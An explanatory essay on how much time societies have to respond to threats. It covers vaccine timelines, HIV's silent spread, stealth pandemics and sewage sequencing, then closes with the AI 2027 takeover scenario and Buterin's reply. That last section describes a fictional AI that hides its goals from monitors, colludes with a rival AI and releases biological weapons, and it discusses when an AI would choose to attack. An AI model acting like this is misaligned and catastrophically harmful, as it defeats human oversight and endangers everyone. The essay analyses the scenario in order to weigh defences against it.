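It took 586 days to develop Covid-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. The US government's 2022 biodefence strategy aims to make a vaccine widely available to its residents within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen. The 100 Days Mission, an international programme, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available in 100 days.

Gopal and colleagues conclude from Omicron that countries cannot rely on vaccines against a severe, fast-spreading pandemic. This is right for the first wave, because a new vaccine that met the 100-day target would have arrived in England just as that wave ended. It would have come before the next two waves, which infected 46 and 50 percent of the population, but the virus had changed again by then.

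Meeting the target would have helped far more against the original virus. Scientists published its genome in January 2020, so day 100 fell in late April. The virus had infected an estimated 6 percent or so of the population by 1 May and 13.5 percent by early December, according to the English survey. A vaccine in April would have reached most people before the virus did, largely because lockdowns had slowed the spread. Vaccines are therefore much more useful if other measures slow the spread until they are ready. At Omicron's early pace in South Africa, infections would double about 22 times in 100 days, a several-million-fold increase, if the virus never ran short of people to infect. If precautions stretched the doubling time to 20 days, infections would double only five times, a 32-fold increase.

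The 100 days also leave out the detection delay. Mark Lucera is director of strategy at CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development and leads much of this work. In *From pandemic to preparedness*, Lucera (2026) points out that the 100 days start only once someone has detected and characterised the threat. If a virus circulates unrecognised for two months, even the fastest laboratory starts two months late.

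The world is not close to meeting the target. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) judges it "not yet achievable in many areas". Major donors, including the United States, Britain, Germany and France, cut their funding in 2025, and the US government closed programmes for new vaccines and antiviral drugs. Developers of diagnostic tests struggle to get samples of dangerous pathogens. More than 90 percent of the people consulted by the Secretariat and its partners called this problem critical. World Health Organization members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but as of January 2026 they could not sign it because they were still negotiating how to share pathogens and the benefits of research on them. Governments and companies have also had little practice at starting a response quickly. CEPI held a tabletop exercise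 in Seoul in February 2026 and plans more drills.

AI has made the most difference at the design stage. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* describes how scientists used it to prepare H5N1 bird flu antigens, the parts of the virus that a vaccine trains the immune system to recognise. With these designs ready, scientists could create a vaccine against a new strain within days. An MIT system called VaxSeer chose better vaccine strains than the World Health Organization in nine of the ten influenza seasons compared. CEPI is also planning a Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which would combine data from genetic surveillance, laboratory work, clinical trials and regulators. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* likens it to a ChatGPT for vaccine developers.

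A library of vaccine designs is a partly pre-installed defence because scientists do some of the work before the outbreak. But someone still has to test the vaccine on people, manufacture it and deliver it, so designing it in days instead of weeks shortens the response by only weeks. The Secretariat warns that AI models trained on incomplete data may fail against a truly new pathogen, when people would need them most. It also cites an assessment that found immediate concerns about misuse in almost a quarter of the leading biological AI tools, so advances in these tools could also produce threats that leave less time to respond.

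### What counts as control

Thompson and colleagues argue that whether an outbreak is controllable depends on what control means. Officials may want to eliminate the disease from an area, as they do with Ebola and as Australia and New Zealand did for a time with Covid-19. They may settle for keeping each case from infecting more than one other person on average, which was Britain's aim for mpox in 2022 and 2023. Or they may accept many infections as long as severe cases stay below a set level, such as the number hospitals can handle.

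Each of these aims is a different limit, L, in the inequality for the response window. The response to SARS met the strictest limit. The response to Omicron missed the first two in most countries but arguably met the third where vaccination was high. *Public health considerations for transitioning beyond the acute phase* notes that 70 percent of people in the EU and its close partners had completed their first course of vaccination, and the variant still infected a very large share of them. The vaccines reduced severe illness much more than they reduced infection. In England, about 7 percent of infections in people over 65 led to a hospital stay during most of 2020, compared with about 2 percent during the Delta wave of 2021, after the vaccines arrived. The risk stayed low under Omicron. People had received this protection months earlier, and no response during the wave could have achieved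 the same result.

A limit such as θ < 1/R0 also applies only if officials can carry out the measures. Tracing breaks down when there are more cases than staff can investigate. A team that can investigate 200 new cases a day has spare capacity at 100, but if cases double every four and a half days, it will reach its limit in that time. People who lose their wages in quarantine have a reason to avoid it, and people who fear stigma may not seek a diagnosis, which hindered the response to mpox. The same disease may therefore be controllable in a rich country but not in a poor one, from which it can spread back to the rich country.

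Severe cases also give late warning. People who enter hospital today caught the virus some time ago, and many more have caught it since. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, demand for hospital care kept rising substantially after effective measures were in force. To avoid running out of beds, a government has to act well before they are full, when the measures may look excessive.

### What people can do without being told

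A sick person can stay at home without any order from the government. The formula for imperfect isolation shows how many people have to do so. For the outbreak to shrink, the fraction of transmission after symptoms that isolation prevents must satisfy

ε > (1 − 1/R0)/(1 − θ)

If R0 is 3 and θ is 11 percent, as it might have been for SARS, three quarters of sick people must isolate fully and immediately to stop the outbreak from growing. If θ is 30 percent, 95 percent must. Above 33 percent, the outbreak grows even if every sick person does so. A decentralized response can work even if many people are careless when symptoms appear before people become infectious, but willingness to cooperate is not enough when people don't know they are infectious.

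Isolating is a burden for sick people and protects only others, whereas patching a computer protects its owner. Firms can help by paying sick employees to stay away, and they have some interest in doing so because it protects the rest of their staff. People take more care without being told to when a disease is frightening, as Ebola is, but they have little reason to when it is mild.

Precautions that don't depend on knowing who is infected are better suited to a high θ. Households can wear masks and avoid crowds, and firms can let people work from home. But people can stay at home only while others keep supplying food, water and power, and those workers caught Covid-19 at particularly high rates. N95 masks were the main protection available to them. Gopal and colleagues cite laboratory measurements in which these masks blocked 79 to 90 percent of coronavirus particles when worn correctly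 and 57 to 86 percent when worn loosely.

Testing can identify infected people who have no symptoms, and a household with a kit can use it without permission. Getting enough accurate tests to everyone is harder, and usually requires public money and a regulator. Contact tracing needs public authority even more, because tracers must learn whom a stranger has met and persuade or compel those people to stay at home. Approving vaccines, paying people in quarantine and closing large gatherings also need public authority. Officials need the public's cooperation as well. Thompson and colleagues attribute South Korea's low early death toll partly to people's acceptance of mass testing and tracing, while Italy and Britain needed stricter measures to limit the spread.

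## HIV and the scenario of a silent pandemic

People who catch HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, can pass it on for years before they fall seriously ill. HIV spreads far more slowly than Omicron, but it had been spreading for about sixty years and had reached five continents by the time doctors described AIDS in 1981. A slow threat can therefore leave as little time to respond as a fast one. Some biosecurity researchers worry about a virus that would combine HIV's long delay before serious illness with the speed of Covid-19, because it could infect most of the world before anyone had a reason to look for it.

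### Sixty years of unnoticed spread

The genes of a virus change at a fairly steady rate as it spreads, so researchers can compare samples to estimate when the viruses last had a common ancestor and how quickly infections multiplied afterwards. *The early spread and epidemic ignition of HIV-1 in human populations* (Faria, 2014) applied this method to samples from central Africa. The common ancestor of the pandemic strain probably circulated around 1920 in Kinshasa, now the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. By about 1937 the virus had crossed the river to Brazzaville and reached Lubumbashi, a mining city with a busy railway link.

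Until about 1960, infections doubled roughly every seven years, only a little faster than Kinshasa's population grew. After that they doubled about every 2.6 years. At those rates, one infection in 1920 would have become about 12,000 by 1980, or about 300,000 at the upper ends of the ranges Faria gives. *AIDS*, an encyclopedia article, puts the worldwide total by 1980 at 100,000 to 300,000. The calculation fits that total reasonably well, given that the growth rates cover only central Africa and the virus later spread faster in some other places.

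A blood sample taken in Kinshasa in 1959 and a tissue sample taken there in 1960 contain HIV. Researchers found the virus only much later, because in 1960 nobody knew to look for it or had the tools to find it.

The discovery of AIDS in 1981 owed something to luck. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, was the only American supplier of a drug for a very rare pneumonia. A CDC technician noticed several requests for patients who had no known reason to catch it. On 5 June the agency published a report on five such patients, all young men in Los Angeles. If AIDS had first appeared as a more common illness, doctors might have taken longer to see a pattern.

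### Two curves

Jonathan Mann, who led the World Health Organization's AIDS programme in the late 1980s, told Epi Monitor that AIDS was several successive epidemics, starting with infection by the virus. Visible illness came years later. In a simplified model, infections double every year and everyone falls ill exactly ten years after infection.

| Year | People infected so far | People who have fallen ill so far |
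|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

The illness curve is the infection curve moved ten years to the right. If illness takes I years to appear and infections double every T years, then for each person who has fallen ill there are

2^(I/T)

who have caught the virus, or 1,024 in this example. Officials who watch only for illness cannot have a detection delay shorter than I, so they can succeed only if

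I + R < T × log2(L/H0)

A disease that starts with one infection will have infected nearly everyone in the world after about 33 doublings. If it causes no symptoms for the first ten years, this will happen before the first patient falls ill as long as infections double in less than about three and a half months. HIV never came close to spreading that fast, but infections with many respiratory viruses double within days.

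Real incubation periods vary from person to person. *Estimating the incidence and diagnosed proportion of HIV infections in Japan* describes the method epidemiologists use to allow for this. If i(s) is the rate of new infections at time s, and f(u) is the probability density for falling ill a time u after infection, the rate of new illness at time t is

a(t) = ∫ i(s) f(t − s) ds

Researchers know a from AIDS diagnoses and f from patients whose date of infection is known, so they can work backwards to i. In this way, Bosh, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated Annual Number of HIV Infections*, estimate that 20,000 people in the United States caught HIV in 1981. Doctors diagnosed an estimated 318 people with AIDS that year, so there were about 63 new infections for every new patient. New infections peaked at about 130,400 a year in 1984 and 1985, while AIDS diagnoses kept rising until 1992.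 (The early infection figures are averages over two to four years, so the exact timing of the peak is uncertain.)

Even a perfect count of AIDS patients would have missed people who were infected but not yet ill. The CDC at first counted only people with a proven rare cancer or a life-threatening infection that had no other explanation, which kept out false cases but limited the count to the last stage of the disease. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2016), in *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics*, simulated Ebola outbreaks in which officials recorded every symptom and death perfectly and knew exactly how the disease spread. When the estimated chance of a major outbreak was between 50 and 60 percent, the true chance could be anywhere from 23 to 83 percent, because nobody knew how many people were infected but had no symptoms yet. The problem is much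 worse with HIV, which typically takes years to cause AIDS if untreated, while Ebola's incubation period lasts days or weeks.

Recognizing the epidemic still helped. By 1986 new infections in the United States had fallen to about 84,000 a year, and Bosh and colleagues credit much of the long decline to people with HIV, people at risk and activists, working alongside scientists and officials. A long silent period also leaves time for treatment. US deaths among people with AIDS fell by 63 percent between 1995 and 1998, as combination drug therapy came into use, and many people infected years earlier lived to receive it. But effective treatment arrived about fifteen years after the first report. It would have come too late for nearly everyone infected by 1981 if the virus had caused AIDS within three years instead of ten.

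### Stealth and wildfire

Gopal and colleagues imagine two pandemics that could each bring down a society by disabling the workers who supply food, water, power and law enforcement. They define the first, a "wildfire" pandemic, as more contagious than Omicron and fatal to more than a fifth of patients. Everyone knows about it quickly, and the danger is that too many workers will die or refuse to go to work. Fear alone could keep too many of them at home, even if the risk to each worker were low.

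The pathogen in a "stealth" pandemic causes mild symptoms or none while it spreads, then disables or kills people years later. It need not be nearly as contagious as one that people notice, because nobody takes precautions against it. Isolating the sick, which stopped SARS, achieves almost nothing when nearly all transmission comes from people without symptoms.

In a wildfire pandemic, defenders know what is happening but have little time to respond. In a stealth pandemic, they may have years before the harm begins, but they won't know they need to act unless someone looks for the virus itself. Gopal and colleagues believe such a virus would almost certainly go undetected today, because laboratories rarely sequence samples from people with an ordinary cold.

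They estimate how likely each pandemic is in a given year, for three possible origins.

| Origin | Condition | Wildfire | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | None | 0 to 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| Accident, per laboratory | A weapons laboratory is working on such an agent | 0.62 to 7.9% | 0.12 to 4.8% |
| Accident, per programme | A weapons programme is working on such an agent | 1.4 to 8.6% | 0.28 to 5.2% |
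| Deliberate release | Credible instructions are public | 1.4 to 22.2% | 0.28 to 13.4% |

All of these probabilities except the one for nature assume that the condition already holds, and Gopal and colleagues do not estimate how likely that is. If there is a 1 percent chance that some programme is working on a stealth agent this year, the chance of an accidental pandemic from such a programme is between 0.003 and 0.05 percent.

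Even if the conditions are granted, the estimates are based on very little evidence. There is no past stealth pandemic to count, so the figure for natural pandemics takes the estimate that a single historical example would have given and cuts it at least tenfold. The laboratory figure starts from infection rates in American civilian laboratories and multiplies them by five, a guess at how much less safe a secret weapons laboratory would be. The programme figure relies on one known outbreak, from a suspected Soviet smallpox test in 1971, plus up to two more that the government might have concealed. The figure for deliberate release starts from a count of between one and four people in fifty years who had both the training and the wish to kill indiscriminately, then adjusts for others who might have sought the training. The wildfire threshold is also a guess. Most health workers kept working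 during the SARS outbreak, which killed about a tenth of patients, so the threshold assumes that at least twice that death rate would be needed to keep essential workers at home.

The ranges support the conclusion that a stealth pandemic is much more likely to be caused by people than to arise naturally, but they are little help in judging whether to expect one this century.

### Could one pathogen do all this?

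No known pathogen of humans or animals spreads quickly, stays silent for years and then kills most of its hosts. HIV does the last two. The chickenpox virus spreads fast and can return decades later as shingles, but shingles seldom kills. Some two billion people carry tuberculosis bacteria without symptoms, and fewer than one in 500 of them die of the disease each year. Gopal and colleagues accept all this but argue that, while evolution does not select for this combination, a capable adversary would want it because it is so hard to defend against.

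There are good reasons to doubt that an adversary would succeed. Anyone who wanted to be sure that a virus caused severe harm after several years would have to wait that long. The virus might also lose this property as it spreads, because viruses keep changing and delayed harm to the host does not help them spread.

The scenario is also less plausible because some patients fall ill sooner than others. Even if only one infected person in 10,000 falls seriously ill early, a million infections will produce a hundred early patients. Five patients were enough to start the investigation in 1981, but they had an exceptionally rare illness. Doctors could easily miss a hundred scattered cases of a more common one.

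These doubts make it less likely that a pandemic would spread completely undetected, but one detected late could still be disastrous. If early patients revealed the virus only after a fifth of the world had caught it, the response would come too late for more than a billion people.

### Whether AI makes engineered outbreaks more likely

Deliberate release requires credible instructions, and the estimate then depends on how many people could and would follow them. AI could affect both. Gopal and colleagues expected in 2023 that AI would speed up biological discovery and give more people access to dangerous knowledge.

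AI developers have since treated this as a serious possibility. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies described these measures as precautions and did not claim to have shown that their models gave decisive help. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that builds early warning systems for stealth pandemics, goes further, writing that the most advanced models can give an attacker "surprisingly useful advice". Governments want better evidence, and in February 2026 SecureBio, the non-profit behind the observatory, announced on its blog that the European Commission had chosen it to develop biological tests for AI models.

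This is fairly good evidence that AI can supply knowledge that an attacker would otherwise lack. It is weaker evidence about the number of outbreaks, since an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and the intention to cause mass death. In the estimate by Gopal and colleagues, doubling the number of people who have both the ability and the intention doubles the annual chance of a deliberate release. AI has probably increased the number who have the ability, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

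Prevention can target the steps that AI advice alone cannot accomplish. One widely supported measure would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Gopal and colleagues complained in 2023 that people had known for 17 years that universal screening was needed, but no country had made it compulsory.

### Finding a virus that nobody is looking for

The usual laboratory test for a virus, PCR, looks for a genetic sequence chosen in advance, so it can't find a virus that nobody has described. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads whatever genetic material is in a sample. A laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA from a sewage sample and runs them through a machine that reads millions or billions of short fragments. Software then sorts these fragments, known as reads, and picks out any that look suspicious.

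Bradshaw's *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats* distinguishes static from dynamic detection. Static detection examines the sequences themselves for features such as resemblance to a known dangerous virus or signs of genetic engineering. It can work from a single sample, but it misses threats that don't match its assumptions. Dynamic detection looks for sequences that become more common from week to week. Any virus that causes a pandemic has to do this, so this method is much harder to evade. However, it requires a long series of samples and produces more false alarms, since harmless microbes also become more common at times. The observatory's current system looks for signs of engineering, and human analysts examine what the software flags.

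Sewage sampling covers many people cheaply. The Nucleic Acid Observatory calls sewage "a city in a cup", but it also contains vast numbers of other microbes, which can make a rare virus hard to detect. Nasal swabs contain less of this background material, and pooling many swabs into one sample reduces the sequencing needed. But someone has to collect each swab, so costs rise quickly with the number of people. Bradshaw suggests using sewage for broad coverage and following up any alarm with samples from individuals, who can then receive medical examinations.

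Aircraft sewage is attractive for detecting new viruses because long-distance travellers carry them around the world. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, cautions that detection can depend more on how much the other microbes in the sewage obscure the virus than on whose sewage a laboratory samples.

### How many people would already have it

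The share of people already infected when a virus is detected depends on how much of the virus reaches the sample and how many fragments the laboratory sequences. The Nucleic Acid Observatory measures how much reaches the sample with RA(1%), the fraction of all sequenced fragments that come from a virus when 1 percent of people have it. The observatory estimated RA(1%) for sixteen human viruses from public health data and existing sequencing data. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes the statistical model that developed from this work.

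If the software needs k reads from a virus to raise an alarm, and the laboratory reads n fragments in total, the share of people infected at detection is about

p = 1% × k / (n × RA(1%))

Suppose the virus accounts for one read in ten million when 1 percent of people have it, and the alarm needs 100 reads of the virus. Sequencing a billion reads a week would detect the virus when 1 percent of people have it, and ten billion would detect it at 0.1 percent. A virus that left a hundredth as much genetic material in sewage would need a hundred times as much sequencing for the same result.

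That difference can decide whether the threat can be answered after it begins. Suppose a stealth virus starts with one person in a country of 100 million, infections double every ten days, and the virus causes no illness for three years. The government wants to keep infections below 10 percent of the population and needs 60 days after detection to confirm the threat and stop its growth. Infections reach 10 percent after 23.2 doublings, so the response window is about 232 days. The last column of the table allows for growth slowing as the virus runs out of people to infect, as it did for the worms.

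| First sign | Day of detection | Share infected at detection | Share infected when the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed illness | 1,095 | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
| Sequencing, 1 billion reads a week | 199 | 1% | 39% |
| Sequencing, 10 billion reads a week | 166 | 0.1% | 6% |

With the smaller programme, detection and response take 259 days in total, which is longer than the window, so the threat must still be prevented. The larger programme reduces the total to 226 days, which is within the window by only six days, so a week's delay in shipping the samples would make the response too late.

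Each further 33 days of warning requires ten times as much sequencing. If infections doubled every three days, the same tenfold increase would gain only ten days. Bradshaw is pessimistic about detecting a stealth virus early enough to stamp it out, but argues that detection would still help greatly even after one person in a hundred had caught it. In the example, 39 percent of people infected is a terrible result, but 61 million people are still uninfected.

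Working programmes have grown quickly but remain small. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents 1,206 samples that the CASPER network collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. That is about 45 samples per site in two years, although some sites may have joined late. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) reported a grant of $3.03 million to expand to three large sequencing runs a week. Each run produces roughly 25 billion reads, so the total is well above the ten billion in the example. But the reads are split among many sites, and a virus that starts far from any of them will have spread widely before it reaches one.

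The observatory has since become SecureBio Detection. Its researchers are not impartial judges of the danger, since Bradshaw and Kevin Esvelt, a co-founder of SecureBio, both helped write the stealth scenario. But their case for early warning doesn't depend on the perfect stealth virus, because the same sequencing could find a new respiratory virus that does make people ill.

### Acting before anyone is ill

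Detecting a virus by sequencing prevents harm only if people act on the finding. In 2013, sewage monitoring in the Israeli town of Rahat found poliovirus before any child was paralysed, and health officials quickly organised mass vaccination. But they already knew what polio does and had a vaccine. With an unknown virus, officials would have to ask people to change their lives because of a genetic sequence, while hospitals were no busier than usual.

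Gopal and colleagues think that elected politicians would be among the least likely to act, since they would risk their careers to prevent a disaster due after they had left office. They propose recruiting a network of respected scientists and doctors in advance to assess an alarm within days. If the genome plainly showed malicious engineering, these experts could agree on a warning at once. In a less obvious case, they would have to issue a more tentative warning and look for further evidence.

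Investigators would then use ordinary tests to find infected people, probably starting with frequent flyers and airport staff, and examine them for early signs of the expected harm. Waiting for these results would make the warning more credible, but many more people could be infected in the meantime. If confirmation and persuasion took an extra 30 days in the example, 34 percent of the population would have the virus by the time the response took effect, even with the larger sequencing programme.

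Some institutions can act without waiting for the whole public to agree. Armed forces could order their personnel to take precautions. This would protect people who might have to keep essential services running and show the public that the government believed its own warning. Research on treatments could begin at once, and the prospect of a cure would give people a reason to get tested, since many would rather not know they have a fatal infection if nothing can be done about it.

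Even so, Gopal and colleagues expect a substantial part of the population to dismiss the warning as a conspiracy. Others would believe it at first but struggle to stay careful for months without visible deaths. A decentralized response would therefore be weaker here than it was against AIDS, when people at risk had seen friends fall ill and die.

### Masks, filters and germicidal light

Good equipment protects people whatever their neighbours believe. Gopal and colleagues want governments to stockpile something better than N95 masks for essential workers. The best existing design is a powered respirator, which blows filtered air into a hood or face covering so that contaminated air can't leak in around the edges. Its filters remove at least 99.97 percent of particles. Tight-fitting masks without a fan need individual fitting, and more than 90 percent of people who wear them for long periods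 get headaches or skin problems. Today's powered respirators are expensive and noisy, so Gopal and colleagues propose a quieter one, priced at about $200, that workers could wear all day for months.

A stockpile of protective equipment would be most valuable in a wildfire pandemic, when workers would know they needed it. In a stealth pandemic, the equipment would go unused until someone detected the virus and persuaded people to wear it.

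Cleaner indoor air needs neither step. Ventilation, filters and germicidal lamps work year-round against any airborne virus, including one that nobody has discovered. Ultraviolet lamps mounted high on classroom walls helped to suppress infections in some American schools in the 1940s, but did much less where the children travelled together in buses without lamps. As with the networks that filtered Code Red, protecting one place helps less if people catch the infection in another.

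Newer lamps use ultraviolet light at 222 nanometres. The outer layers of the skin and eyes absorb most of this light before it can damage living cells underneath. Gopal and colleagues report that, at the exposure allowed in North American workplaces, it inactivates 90 percent of airborne viruses within a minute, which they estimate is about nine times the effect of an aircraft's ventilation. If the air mixes evenly, the ratio is closer to seven. The international guideline allows only about a twentieth of that exposure, so the benefit depends heavily on which safety limit a country adopts. Gopal and colleagues call for more research on safety and for trials that measure how many infections the lamps prevent in real buildings.

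Partial protection could still make a large difference. Suppose the virus in the example has an R0 of 2, as Gopal and colleagues assume for a typical stealth agent, and cleaner air prevents 30 percent of transmission. Each person then infects 1.4 others instead of 2, and the doubling time rises from ten days to 25. If the smaller sequencing programme detects the virus at 1 percent, the government has 83 days before infections reach 10 percent, instead of 33. A response that took 60 days would hold infections to about 5 percent. If cleaner air prevented more than half of transmission, the virus would die out even if no one detected it.

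The owner of an office or a school can install air-cleaning equipment without coordinating with anyone. Infectious disease costs American employers an estimated $300 billion a year in lost productivity, so reducing colds and influenza could repay part of the equipment's cost even if no pandemic came. But much transmission happens at home, where few people would install such equipment, and clean air does not protect against viruses that spread through sex or blood, such as HIV.

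## A covert AI takeover and the dispute over distributed defence

No AI system has taken control of a country, and experts disagree about whether one could. The best-known detailed account of such a takeover is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In one of its two endings, the harm arrives much as it would in a stealth pandemic, except that the AI chooses when to cause it and waits until nobody can stop it.

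### The takeover ending

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are running at about fifty times human thinking speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it.

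| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but no proof |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own interests |
| December 2027 | Senior officials start to rely on Agent-5's advice. This is probably the last month in which people could have kept control |
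| 2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and the US armed forces adopt it. It reaches a secret understanding with China's leading AI |
| 2029 | The United States and China replace both systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which inherits the goals of both |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 triggers biological weapons that have silently infected almost everyone. Most people die within hours |

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then added one in which the company slows down and people stay in control, but they recommend neither ending. They compare predicting the strategy of such capable systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, so the later details deserve little confidence.

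Their forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. In a note added in November 2025, they say that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, companies would reach that point in mid-2027. They also acknowledge some wrong predictions, including that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. Their forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account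 for government intervention.

### When the chance to respond ends

In the story, nobody can respond once the killing starts, because most people die within hours and the AI already runs the factories, the weapons and much of the government. People lose their chance to stop the AI at the end of 2027, two and a half years before anyone dies. The limit L that matters is therefore the amount of control the AI has gained, because deaths stay at zero until it is too late to respond.

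The response window lasts about four months from September 2027. Researchers notice the problem within weeks, but the committee votes against responding. The takeover can therefore be stopped until about December 2027 by switching off one company's model, but the later killing must be prevented before it begins.

The window closes so early because of several assumptions, any of which could be wrong. One is that algorithmic progress runs at fifty times its normal pace, which makes DeepCent's two-month lag equivalent to 100 months of ordinary progress. A rival only two months behind may therefore be far behind in ability. Another is that Agent-4's goals stay hidden. Researchers have alarming test results but cannot confirm what the goals are, and their monitoring tools become less useful as Agent-4's successors become more capable.

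The story also depends on power being concentrated. OpenBrain is well ahead of its American competitors, and the one foreign system that understands what is happening has bad goals of its own and joins in. Officials hand over authority because the AI gives excellent advice. Finally, the AI attempts nothing dramatic until it is almost certain to win, so no failed attempt alarms people.

The biological weapons matter less to the argument than they seem to, because if they had killed only half of humanity, Consensus-1 would still have controlled the armies and most of the economy, and could have tried again.

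### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts most of the scenario's technology for the sake of argument. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

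He starts with biology. Cleaner air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, instant testing threefold because infected people would know to isolate, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop even measles, which has an R0 of about 12 to 18. A 20-fold cut would stop it, but after a tenfold cut each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others. A typical stealth virus has an R0 of about 2, so cleaner air alone would stop it if it really cut transmission fourfold.

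This is the strongest part of his reply, because air filters work even if no one has noticed an attack. But they protect only against airborne disease, and he admits that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized drones, which the scenario also includes. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the researcher Abram Demski objects that a superintelligent attacker would probably choose a better method than any people can think of. Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he described, though he still expects people to lose.

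Buterin thinks even imperfect defences would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, if they gave it a high chance of at least partial failure. Suppose an AI can keep a share s of everything it wants without fighting, and an attack would win it everything with probability p and otherwise leave it with nothing. Attacking is the better choice only if p is greater than s, so an AI that already has 95 percent of what it wants would need to be more than 95 percent sure of winning. Deterring such an AI still leaves it in power, and if it expects people to shut it down next month, s is close to zero and even an attack with little chance of success may look worthwhile.

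In computer security, Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, although most people assume that attackers will always find a way in. He argues that developers with excellent bug-finding AI can remove a program's flaws before they release it. Claude's machine-checked proofs for open-source libraries have since partly supported this view. However, secure code only keeps out intruders, and Agent-5 mostly doesn't need to break in because officials invite it into their offices and military systems. Even a country with flawless networks would still have to face Consensus-1's robots and drones.

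His last step is to protect people from manipulation. He wants them to get their information from many separate sources, and to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them when they are being manipulated. A person facing a brilliant persuader would then have the help of a slightly less brilliant adviser. Equipping everyone would take too long, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and key programmers. Kokotajlo answers that in the takeover ending nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think the takeover would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

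### Whether the second-best AI is good enough

All three steps assume that defenders have a capable AI they can trust. Demski points out that in the scenario the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best systems all belong to the same coalition. Those systems could build useless defences or neglect important ones.

Tom Davidson, another researcher in that discussion, suggests that OpenBrain's staff could ask both an early model and human experts for the fifty most promising defences, and treat any good idea the model missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, because differences between the lists are easy to excuse. I think the check would be most useful early on, when human experts can still judge the answers.

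Even a trustworthy AI may be too far behind. Buterin discusses this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays constant. If growth speeds up, the leader pulls away. In symbols, if ability doubles every T months and a rival is g months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(g/T)

With a two-month lag, that factor is 1.26 if ability doubles every six months, 4 if it doubles every month, and 16 if it doubles about every two weeks. In the worst case Buterin describes, a single discovery lets one developer jump ahead and find all the other improvements before anyone else does.

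Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson is less worried about a six-month lag, because physical infrastructure takes years to build. This seems right for air filters, which work equally well however capable the attacker is. It is less convincing for advisers and cyberdefence, where the two sides compete directly.

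### What would have to be in place first

Buterin's wider programme, defensive accelerationism (d/acc), aims to speed up technologies that protect people, preferably ones that don't give a central authority more power. Nearly all of these technologies would have to be in place beforehand to defend against a covert takeover.

| Defence | Who would install it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, ventilation and germicidal lamps | Owners of buildings | An attack that isn't airborne |
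| Sequencing that finds unknown viruses | Health agencies, airports | Nobody acts on the alarm |
| Verified software and hardware for vital systems | Operators of power grids, hospitals and laboratories | Operators give a misaligned AI access |
| Personal AI advisers | Officials first, then everyone | The advisers are misaligned too |
| Locally controlled police and anti-drone defences | Cities and national governments | They all buy from one AI supplier |

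The last row is one of three conditions that Buterin thinks his countermeasures need. The leading AI must not control every local authority, be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, or control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

In the scenario, all these defences would have to be working by about the end of 2027. Buterin admits that much of this is unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world. He relies on the AI boom to make defences quick and cheap to build, but the same boom empowers the attacker, so the tools for building the defences would arrive at the same time as the danger. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own version of the story, and predicted he would find that nobody could build the loyal advisers until 2028, by which time Agent-5 might already be undermining anyone who tried.

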